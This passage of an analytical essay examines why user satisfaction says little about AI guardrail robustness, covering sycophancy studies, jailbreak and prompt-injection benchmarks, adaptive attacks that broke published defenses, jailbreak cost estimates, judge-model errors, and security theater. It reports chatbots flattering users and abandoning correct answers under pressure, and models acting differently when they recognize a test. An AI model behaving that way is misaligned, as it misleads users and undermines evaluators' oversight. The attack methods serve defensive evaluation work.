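Large samples help much more if the question is about events, at least for harms that people can recognize and connect to the product. If a million users accurately said whether a particular harm had happened to them, about 100 would report it with the robust guardrail and about 500 with the weak one, a difference that simple statistics could detect.

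A survey could also reflect very rare failures if they are widely reported. After a jailbreak makes the news, satisfaction might fall among respondents who have only read about it. But the company would learn more by reading the same reports, which at least describe what the attacker did.

### Courtesy and leniency

A chatbot's courtesy and leniency affect users' satisfaction more than its rare failures do, and there is now a good deal of evidence that they can raise satisfaction even when what the chatbot delivers is no better.

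Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared resistance to pressure with approval. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its standing instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two versions were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, meaning that they agreed with users and flattered them. The fourth had no special instructions. In one test, each version answered factual questions and then faced repeated challenges in favor of a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time, the version without instructions 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent. All four scored between 53 and 55 percent on ordinary knowledge questions without any pressure, so the differences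 came from how often they gave in.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day workweek, with one version of the chatbot. The objective version, which had withstood pressure best, got the lowest satisfaction, averaging 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the version without instructions and the two sycophantic ones. So people's ratings failed to distinguish a chatbot that withstood pressure 59.6 percent of the time from one that did so 8.7 percent of the time.

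The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so the participants may never have seen their chatbot abandon a correct answer. The instructions also changed both the chatbots' tone and their willingness to agree, and people may have disliked the objective version's manner. These problems limit what the study shows about preferences, but they matter less here because people who rate a guardrail similarly respond to its manner without having seen it under attack.

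People may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal even when they suspect the answer is wrong. The 599 participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* each rated 18 responses to factual questions, some true and some false, and most also saw a few refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, yet were more satisfied with them than with the refusals. Satisfaction with a bare refusal was about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.91 when participants saw only two refusals, but had no clear effect when they saw four.

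Participants who saw no refusals got nine false answers out of 18, and their average satisfaction was 3.38. Those who saw two explained refusals got eight false answers, and their average was 3.21. The difference in satisfaction is small and only just statistically significant, but it favors the system that gave more false answers. Participants also rated the more cautious systems' answers as no more accurate. The refusals in this experiment were about missing knowledge rather than danger, so they are only an analogy for safety refusals.

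Safety refusals seem to fare worse. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Normal responses won 36 percent of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16 percent and refusals on ethical grounds 8 percent. Ethical refusals won 4 percent of the time against normal responses.

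The evidence from users' behavior is more mixed. A chatbot may refuse a request on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such cases in old chat logs to estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance that the user sends another message. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced it by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of them, a refusal appeared to make another message more likely, though the estimate was very uncertain, and Kireyev traced this to users who kept retrying the refused request. A company that treats continued use as a sign of satisfaction could therefore be counting people who are trying to get past its guardrail as satisfied users.

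People also like flattery. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

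Users may not always want weaker guardrails. Pasch found that they judged ethical refusals less harshly when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. Many parents would presumably be pleased to see a control block something. Satisfaction with guardrails like these may rise with strictness. If so, the fourth premise no longer suggests that weak guardrails get better ratings.

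Users mostly see how strict a guardrail is toward plain requests, and a weak guardrail can refuse those as reliably as a robust one. Either guardrail will reassure a parent who types "how do I make a bomb" and sees a refusal. The vendor could please the same parent further by showing more "blocked" notices, including for harmless pages.

### How far a survey should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations. In its odds form, it says:

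posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability someone gives to the guardrail being robust, divided by the probability they give to it being weak, before seeing the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the guardrail is robust, divided by the probability of getting it if the guardrail is weak. The probability that the guardrail is robust equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 mean a probability of 50 percent.

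Here are three cases with invented numbers. In each, someone starts at even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if robust | Probability if weak | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | about 52% |
| High satisfaction, where weak guardrails please more | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | about 48.5% |
| A competent red team finds nothing | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | about 93% |

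The first case allows for the possibility that companies with good products also tend to be good at security, but even then the survey hardly changes the estimate of the guardrail's strength. In the second case, the lenient guardrail is more popular, so good ratings are very slight evidence of weakness. Bad ratings would then be evidence of strength. A strong guardrail would receive them with probability 0.20 and a weak one with probability 0.15, so belief that the guardrail is strong would rise to about 57 percent.

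In the third case, the probability that the team finds nothing against a robust guardrail is 0.70 rather than 1 because a competent team will sometimes get through even a robust guardrail. The 0.05 probability for a weak guardrail matters more, because the team's failure is informative only if it would almost always break a weak one. A less able team might find nothing 95 percent of the time against a robust guardrail and 60 percent of the time against a weak one. Its failure would raise belief that the guardrail is robust only to about 61 percent. A report that testers "found nothing" is therefore hard to use without some account of who they were and what they tried.

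The strength of the evidence in these calculations depends on the likelihood ratio, not on the approval figure alone. If 94 percent approval is about as likely for a weak guardrail as for a robust one, it is nearly worthless as evidence of robustness, and the same is true of 99 percent. Repeating the survey doesn't help much either. At a likelihood ratio of 1.07 each, it would take about 41 independent favorable surveys to match the one red team, and 41 surveys of the same users with the same questions provide evidence closer to that of a single survey.

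The real probabilities are unknown, so readers can substitute their own for the numbers above. If someone thinks high satisfaction is twice as likely for robust guardrails as for weak ones, a good survey should raise their confidence that a guardrail is robust from 50 to 67 percent. But they need a reason to think users' answers depend that much on robustness, and given the four premises, such a reason is hard to find for most guardrails against misuse.

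### Victims, experts and measures that aim at a feeling

For some measures, there is such a reason, because the users are sometimes the victims and can notice failures. A teenager who turns on a filter against unwanted sexual messages and still gets three a week knows that the filter is failing. The first premise is false here because the failure is visible. The second matters less because, although the senders may not answer the survey, the person they are harming does. The third is false because the failure happens every week. Satisfaction with the filter should therefore be reasonably good evidence of how well it protects people against the senders they currently face, but weak evidence of how well it will protect them against senders who change their methods next month.

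Victims don't notice every kind of harm, so their ratings can miss some of it. Sharma and colleagues also looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that actual harm had followed, ratings varied by the type of harm. Users who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, often said they regretted it, and the share of thumbs-up was well below average. When users had adopted false beliefs, the share was above average, and most of these users still held the belief.

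Expert users, such as security engineers who know what a jailbreak is and what a bad filter looks like, are another possible exception to the first premise, but their expertise doesn't help much if they haven't tested the product. Financial Cryptography quotes Forrester research, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, on how companies judged their own security controls. Nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of security incidents varied widely between companies. Apparently, the people in charge of security were no better than a parent would be at judging their protection from experience.

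Experts may also approve of a product for reasons unrelated to its quality. Anderson notes that managers often buy from well-known suppliers even when they know the product is second-rate, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. He also criticizes how official security evaluations changed. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on, but later schemes had vendors pay for the evaluation, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient evaluator.

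If an engineer attacks a filter for a week and then calls it excellent, that opinion, unlike an ordinary user's, is good evidence that the filter resists attack. But nearly all of its value comes from the attacks, so the vendor should publish what the engineer tried and what happened, and can leave out how satisfied the engineer was.

Finally, the conclusion that satisfaction says little about effectiveness is false for measures meant to affect how users feel. Suppose a woman is getting hundreds of abusive comments a day, and her social media app offers a tool that hides them. If the tool is meant to give her some relief and she says she is relieved, it has worked. She is the best judge of whether she feels relieved, and a tester would have nothing further to discover. The same is true of a chatbot's manner when it declines to discuss suicide methods with someone in distress, insofar as the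 purpose is to avoid making that person feel worse.

Satisfaction also helps to predict whether families will keep an optional filter switched on.

But many measures have more than one purpose. The tool that hides abusive comments may also hide a message threatening to come to the woman's house. She will feel better for not having read it, but she will be in more danger. Her satisfaction is excellent evidence that the tool relieves distress, but not that it keeps her safe from the person who sent the threat.

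## How resistance to attack is measured, and how the measurements can fail

Measuring how well a guardrail resists attack requires someone to attack it, and the result depends heavily on how hard they try. The school could run a list of known jailbreaks through its chatbot's filter and count how many get past. It could also hire someone to study the filter, write attacks for it and rewrite the ones that fail, and record how many hours or dollars a successful attack takes. A filter that blocks 99 percent of the list might still let the hired attacker through within a few hours.

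### Fixed lists of attacks

A fixed test set is a list of prompts that testers collect in advance and run unchanged against every system, as Unit 42 did with the three cloud platforms. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. They also help developers catch accidental damage, because a developer who updates a filter can quickly check whether it still blocks the prompts it used to block.

The main weakness of public test sets is that developers may have seen the prompts. Prompts published online can end up in a filter's training data, and a developer who keeps adjusting a filter until it passes may mostly be fitting it to those prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared how ten publicly available filter models handled 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did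 best on the public prompts, correctly classifying 91.0 percent of them as harmful or harmless, but it classified only 33.8 percent of the new ones correctly. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right on 56.2 percent of the public prompts and 49.7 percent of the new ones. A buyer choosing between these two filters by their public scores would have picked the one that did worse on new prompts.

The sample of new prompts is small, but its margin of error, about 8 points either way, is far too small to explain a drop of 57 points. Qwen3Guard may have memorized public prompts, or the new prompts may have been of a different and harder kind. Young acknowledges that the study can't determine which. Some of the new prompts also hardly look harmful. One example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a filter that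 lets it through isn't obviously making a mistake. The figure of 33.8 percent may therefore be too harsh.

### Attacks that adapt to the guardrail

Real attackers aren't limited to a fixed list of attacks. They can design or adjust an attack to target a particular defense, which is called an adaptive attack. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, because a defense that is safe only while its design is secret will fail if the design leaks.

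*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses by this standard. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, and the USENIX Security conference accepted the paper for 2026. Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system acts against its user. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

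The automated attacks all follow the same loop: a program tries some candidate attacks, scores the responses and uses the scores to decide what to try next. None of the methods was fundamentally new. The researchers took existing ones, tuned them to each defense, gave them plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. Four of the results were:

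| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Adds a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against Spotlighting, a standard list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time.

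The researchers used different tests for different defenses, so these figures can't be used to rank the defenses. They also don't show how much work each attack took, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources and asked only whether the defense would break. A filter that a well-equipped laboratory can beat nearly every time may still stop a casual attacker, and the paper recommends filters as a useful but limited protection against unsophisticated attacks.

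The results suggest that a good score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, as is a less able red team's failure to find anything. If most weak defenses pass a test, passing it is not much better evidence than a high satisfaction rating. Failing it is much more informative, because it means attackers can beat the filter with existing methods.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker can keep trying. Language models attacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the agent's response to each attempt and could change its approach, while the agent had no memory of earlier attempts. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the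 time within 15 rounds.

Adaptation may not account for the whole increase. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, 15 independent tries have a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so persistence alone could explain much of the increase. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that stopped after the first attempt would have made all the agents look almost unbreakable.

Averages also concealed large differences. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 percent), but in one scenario the rates were 60 percent for Opus and 7 percent for GPT-5.4. A company that wanted an agent for that one job would learn little from the overall figures. The results also depended on which models did the attacking. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone.

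### Human attackers and the hours they need

Automated search still misses attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the participants 100 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because they got credit for a scenario if any one of them beat it. But real attackers are also numerous and can copy whoever succeeds.

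Skilled people eventually get through nearly every guardrail, so the effort they need is a more useful measure than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore times its experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak that would draw out help with biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the forbidden information they drew out was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide.

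The 40-fold difference comes from one pair of systems, and the two times cover different kinds of work. Against the earlier system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent discovering it. Against the later system, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The comparison is fair from an attacker's point of view, since attackers can use public vulnerabilities too. But the time to jailbreak a system then depends on what people already know as well as on the guardrail. If somebody published the 7-hour jailbreak, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the developer fixed the vulnerability.

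The times also depend on who is attacking and what they want. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, gives 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer could truthfully say that experts need hours to break its model, and a parent worried about self-harm advice would learn nothing from that. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break, either. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. It thinks the effort a company puts into its defenses matters most.

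### What zero successes prove

Sometimes testers find nothing. Suppose the school's hired attacker makes 300 attempts on the filter and all of them fail. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

For *p* = 1 percent, this probability is about 0.049, so a filter that let through 1 percent of attempts would produce a clean result only about one time in 20. A worse filter would do so less often. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

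An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. So a patient attacker could still probably beat, in an afternoon, a filter that stopped every attack in the test. With only 20 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts.

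Even these bounds are too optimistic if the attacker adapts. The rule of three assumes that the tester's attempts resemble random draws from the same pool as the attacks the filter will face later. But an attacker learns from failures, so the hundredth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, it will nearly always work, both for the attacker and for anyone they share it with. The tester's attempts can also be too similar to count separately, since 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to one attempt than to 300.

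Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If a filter blocks a certain attack every time, repeating it 100 times gains the attacker nothing, and the 63 percent figure is too high. The bound applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried, so another kind could still succeed no matter how many times that one failed.

The same caution applies to the latest results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the testing company Gray Swan, lists how often jailbreaks work in a single attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 tries against the OpenAI model and 12 against the Google one.

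Those numbers of tries could be far too high or far too low. A rate of 1.4 percent might come from a few attacks that nearly always work and many that never do. Someone who knew the right attack would then need one try, and someone who didn't might never succeed. A rate per attempt also leaves out the risk of getting caught, which grows with repeated tries because a company's monitors have more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

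### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Testers can also measure effort in money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (July 2026) did this for the nonprofit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, using the flagship models of four companies. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 random combinations of these blocks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

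The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 more requests, then ran the combinations that still remained on all 360. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain.

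| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The last column mixes averages with lower bounds. The $58 and $278 are averages, which the researchers got by dividing what they spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. They found none for the other two models, so they used the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3 percent, and an attacker drawing at random should expect to try at least about 330. The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of that search, and the true cost could be far higher.

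Timm and colleagues also give a fairer comparison. They estimate the costs for an imagined attacker who screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak, and they correct for nearly identical combinations. The estimates are between $102 and $206 for Grok in four of the five domains, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. If the attacker skips the screening, the highest Gemini estimate rises to about $6,200. The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on how the attacker works, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

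The fifth domain is biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This fits the AISI finding that developers defend biology most heavily. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise. It describes a $58 attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every domain, although no combination reached the 75 percent threshold for Grok 4.5 in biology.

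An attacker with some experience can be more than ten times as likely to find a universal jailbreak as a random search suggests. Against Grok, 6.3 percent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. Against Gemini, the shares were 1.8 and 46 percent. Both sets used the same building blocks, and the expert hadn't tailored the combinations to a particular model.

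The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more impressive, because the expert failed too. But the researchers excluded attacks that repeatedly query the target and adjust to its responses, because these would have cost too much to run at this scale. The researchers say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test was meant as a minimum that every leading model should pass, and it doesn't show how these two models would do against the sort of attacks that broke the 12 defenses. AISI has made early progress toward a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which hints that such attacks might work on it.

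### When the judge is wrong

When a test produces thousands of responses, most researchers use another language model to judge which are harmful. Any response that model misclassifies is counted wrongly in the results.

Timm and colleagues measured their own judge's mistakes by having red-teamers label 600 responses. After a second look at the disagreements, the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the responses that weren't successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6 percent of those that were. False alarms at this rate can hardly explain the universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that never worked would need at least 54 false alarms in 72 requests to count as universal. The misses matter more, because if the judge consistently missed 23.6 percent of real successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of the requests would score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. To reach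 the threshold, it would have to work on about 98 percent.

In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 percent. The judge's errors could therefore partly explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology, but probably not fully. That miss rate comes from only 60 responses, and the judge presumably misses fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Otherwise it's hard to explain how 385 of the expert's combinations passed against Grok.

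The researchers accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks but argue that the comparison between models holds, because the judge missed similar shares for Gemini (24.7 percent) and Grok's previous version (23.0 percent). That argument doesn't extend to the two strongest models. The 600 responses included some from older Claude and GPT models, but the labelers ended up with no successful jailbreaks of either, so nobody knows what share the judge would miss.

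False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attack gets many tries and one flagged response counts as success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless responses, independently each time, and an attack tries each request 100 times. The attack would appear to succeed on about 90 percent of requests even if every response was harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four published judges with human labels for more than 6,000 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated tries looked strongest, but it came last after correction for false alarms. Having several judges vote didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed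 on the wrong verdict.

"Coin flip" is too strong a description of automated judging in general. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals. Those are very common and almost any judge gets them right, so the judges' accuracy over all responses would be higher. But the confusing cases, on which the judges were close to guessing, determine the attack success rate, because every reported success is a response that some judge flagged.

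An attack can be correctly judged successful even when the response would be useless to the attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues required specific, usable-looking detail but didn't check whether it was accurate. Both would count a confident recipe for a weapon that could never function as a success. These criteria are reasonable for measuring whether the guardrail held, but they are a poor measure of how much danger followed.

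### Narrow tests and gentle testers

Even a perfect judge could score only the attacks that somebody tried. Young used single prompts in English, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations or other languages. FAR.AI tested models in chat, not as agents. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. AISI saw this in a few cases when it reviewed over 2,700 transcripts from its own testing.

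The people who choose the attacks often have a reason not to try very hard. A company that finds a hole in its own filter has to fix it, delay the product or admit to it. Searching less thoroughly costs less and produces a better number. Researchers who invent a defense have a similar incentive, because a near-zero attack success rate makes for a better paper.

The closest thing to direct evidence of gentle testing is the gap Nasr and colleagues found between the original results and their own. It doesn't prove that anyone held back on purpose. Strong automated attacks are slow and expensive and need a lot of tuning, so some authors may have lacked the money or the skill. Researchers also don't always follow these incentives. Nasr and colleagues beat Google's Model Armor filter more than 90 percent of the time, even though several of them worked at Google DeepMind. They recommend that anyone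 who proposes a defense spend some time trying to break it by hand, and release it in a form that others can easily attack.

Outside testers can have the opposite incentive, to count successful attacks generously, because they get more attention for finding a $58 jailbreak than for finding none. This is a good reason to read their methods, and FAR.AI made its own easier to assess by publishing its judge's error rates.

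Developers' own reports are often harder to check. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the one before it. Such a comparison can show that a guardrail has improved even if it is still weak, as when breaking it takes 20 minutes instead of 10. A developer can also truthfully report that a red team found nothing after giving the team only two days or ruling out the attacks the developer is most worried about.

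## Security theater: measures that reassure without protecting

A developer that gives its red team two days and then announces that the team found nothing may reassure customers without making them any safer. Critics call such reassurance security theater. In *Security Theater*, Popik traces the term to *Beyond Fear* (2003), in which the security expert Bruce Schneier used it for countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality."

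Schneier later defined security theater in two slightly different ways. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines it by purpose, as security designed primarily to make people feel more secure. *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines it by effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving security at all. A hospital alarm that exists mainly to calm parents, but would also catch the occasional kidnapper, is theater by the first definition but not the second. The definition by effect is easier to apply because it doesn't require guessing at motives. A measure is theater if it makes people feel safer while doing little to make them safer.

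### Feeling safe and being safe

People can feel safe or unsafe, and be safe or unsafe, in any combination. For a parent at the school with the homework chatbot, the four combinations are:

| | The filter is hard to get around | Any pupil can get around the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The parent feels safe | Justified confidence | False confidence |
| The parent feels unsafe | Needless worry | Justified worry |

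Security theater usually produces false confidence, but knowing whether people feel safe and whether they are safe doesn't settle whether a particular measure is theater. Suppose a company sells useless burglar alarms in a town with no burglars. The customers feel safe and are safe, yet the alarms contribute nothing. Identifying theater requires comparing what happens with the measure to what would have happened without it.

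Schneier writes in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* that you can make people feel more secure either by making them more secure and hoping they notice, or by changing only the feeling and hoping they don't. He thinks people notice when they have seen enough successes and failures to draw a conclusion and emotion doesn't distort their judgment too much. Residents of a town will soon learn whether a new burglar alarm works, because burglaries are common enough to count. If a country had no terrorist attacks before or after it installed an antiterrorism system, its citizens have learned almost nothing about whether the system works.

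Security theater is easy to confuse with fraud, in which a seller lies about what a product does, but theater doesn't require a lie. In 2007 Kip Hawley, the head of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), said that confiscating passengers' cigarette lighters was security theater, and the agency stopped confiscating many types of lighter. Officers had really been taking the lighters away, but this did little to make flying safer.

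Engineers may build a filter in good faith, test it and find that it doesn't work. Calling the filter security theater would be unfair if the company then withdraws or repairs it, but it becomes theater if the company leaves it running, still broken, because customers like it.

The third is deterrence. A visible camera may persuade a thief to go elsewhere, which makes the shop safer even if the camera has no film. Like security theater, deterrence works through appearances, but it changes what attackers do as well as how customers feel.

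### Airport screening in the United States

TSA surveyed passengers at 16 US airports in the first half of May 2023 and received 13,449 responses. Of those who responded, 93 percent were satisfied with their experience and 94 percent were confident in the officers' ability to keep air travel safe (Government Executive, *TSA survey reveals 93% of travelers satisfied with passenger experience*, 2023). The agency's customer service manager called the confidence rating "really meaningful," and TSA (2024) listed both percentages among its achievements for the year.

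In TSA's analysis, passengers' confidence was more closely linked to officers' professionalism and respect, and to passengers' understanding of the procedures, than to whether the wait seemed reasonable. About 95 percent of passengers surveyed said the officers they dealt with were professional, and the same share said officers treated them with respect. Passengers are good judges of both, but they can't tell whether the same officer missed a gun in the next passenger's bag.

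Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, have tested airport screening by trying to smuggle weapons and explosives past officers. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a 2015 ABC News report that screening had failed to stop the inspectors 95 percent of the time. In the 2017 tests, it failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked a source familiar with the classified findings whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source said they were "in the ballpark" and that this was an improvement on 2015.

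The 94 percent confidence figure and the 95 percent failure figure are eight years apart, and TSA changed its training and procedures in between, so together they don't show that the passengers were fooled. The results of later tests are classified, so the public doesn't know the failure rate in May 2023, which may have been much lower. The two figures also measure different things. The passengers rated the officers' ability to keep air travel safe, while the inspectors tested whether checkpoints caught people who were trying hard to get something through.

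The passengers may have been right that air travel was safe. Schneier argues that terrorism is rare, partly because attacks are difficult to carry out, and that the best defenses, such as intelligence and police investigation, are largely invisible. He cites the London "liquid bombers", whom the authorities caught through ordinary police work before they reached an airport. If he is right, many passengers credited the officers in front of them with safety that came mostly from elsewhere.

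The US figures show that an agency whose checkpoints had done very badly in the last two publicly reported rounds of tests could later get excellent ratings. The ratings don't indicate whether the agency had fixed the problem, and they don't prove that airport screening is theater. British passengers' satisfaction has been similarly steady. *Air passenger experience of security screening*, a government survey, found that 85 percent of passengers were satisfied in 2019 and 87 percent in 2023 at the five airports it covered in both years. Their most common complaint was about queues.

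TSA argues that courtesy helps security because passengers who trust officers follow instructions more readily, which frees the officers to look for threats. This is plausible, but the passenger survey can't confirm it because it didn't measure detection. Researchers could test it by comparing detection rates before and after customer service training.

### When the covert tests are flawed

Covert tests can also reassure for bad reasons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined TSA's covert testing in *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA had teams from headquarters and teams of airport staff run the same test scenarios. If both did the job properly, they should have found similar detection rates nationally. GAO compared the rates over three six-month periods, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half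 of 2018. In every period, checkpoint detection rates were lower in the headquarters teams' tests than in the airport teams' tests, and the difference exceeded the limit TSA had set for trustworthy results. The results for checked baggage agreed closely enough.

The auditors saw how an airport's testing team could reveal that a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screening officer said officers often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag. An officer who recognizes the bag will search it carefully, and the airport will record a success that provides little evidence of how officers screen a stranger's bag.

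The choice of tests was also questionable. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 kinds of attack through the expedited lanes for pre-approved travelers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that the airport and headquarters teams used in 2017 involved those lanes. A separate TSA office ran better tests, choosing airports at random and testing several checkpoints at once so that news couldn't spread, but the agency was slow to act on the results. Starting in 2015, the office submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency process for fixing them. By September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of the nine, and in some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

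### Bomb detectors that detect nothing

Fake bomb detectors allow a cleaner comparison, because testers checked the same device that its users trusted. The best known is the ADE 651, a handle with a swiveling antenna that supposedly pointed toward explosives. The Los Angeles Times' *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013) reports that its seller, James McCormick, based it on a novelty golf ball finder and made an estimated $77.8 million selling it to countries including Iraq, Niger and Saudi Arabia. According to Reuters' *"Shameless" British fraudster jailed for selling fake bomb detectors*, the court heard that the device had no working components. The judge concluded that it had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries in Iraq.

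These sales are poor evidence that the buyers believed in the device. *R v McCormick*, an account of the case on the legal blog View from LL2, quotes an American inspector general's report on allegations of corruption in the Iraqi purchases. According to the blog, as much as $92 million of the $122 million that Iraq spent went back to Iraqi officials as bribes, though estimates of the sums involved don't fit together well. An official who takes a bribe may know that the product is worthless. The soldiers' use of the device at checkpoints is better evidence of trust, since they had to stand next to the cars.

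Users' opinions of the GT200, a similar device from another British company, are better documented. A Thai sergeant interviewed in Isranews' *In praise of GT200 bomb detector* called it "70-80 percent effective" and promised to keep using it. The sergeant recalled a mission when the team found a real bomb with it.

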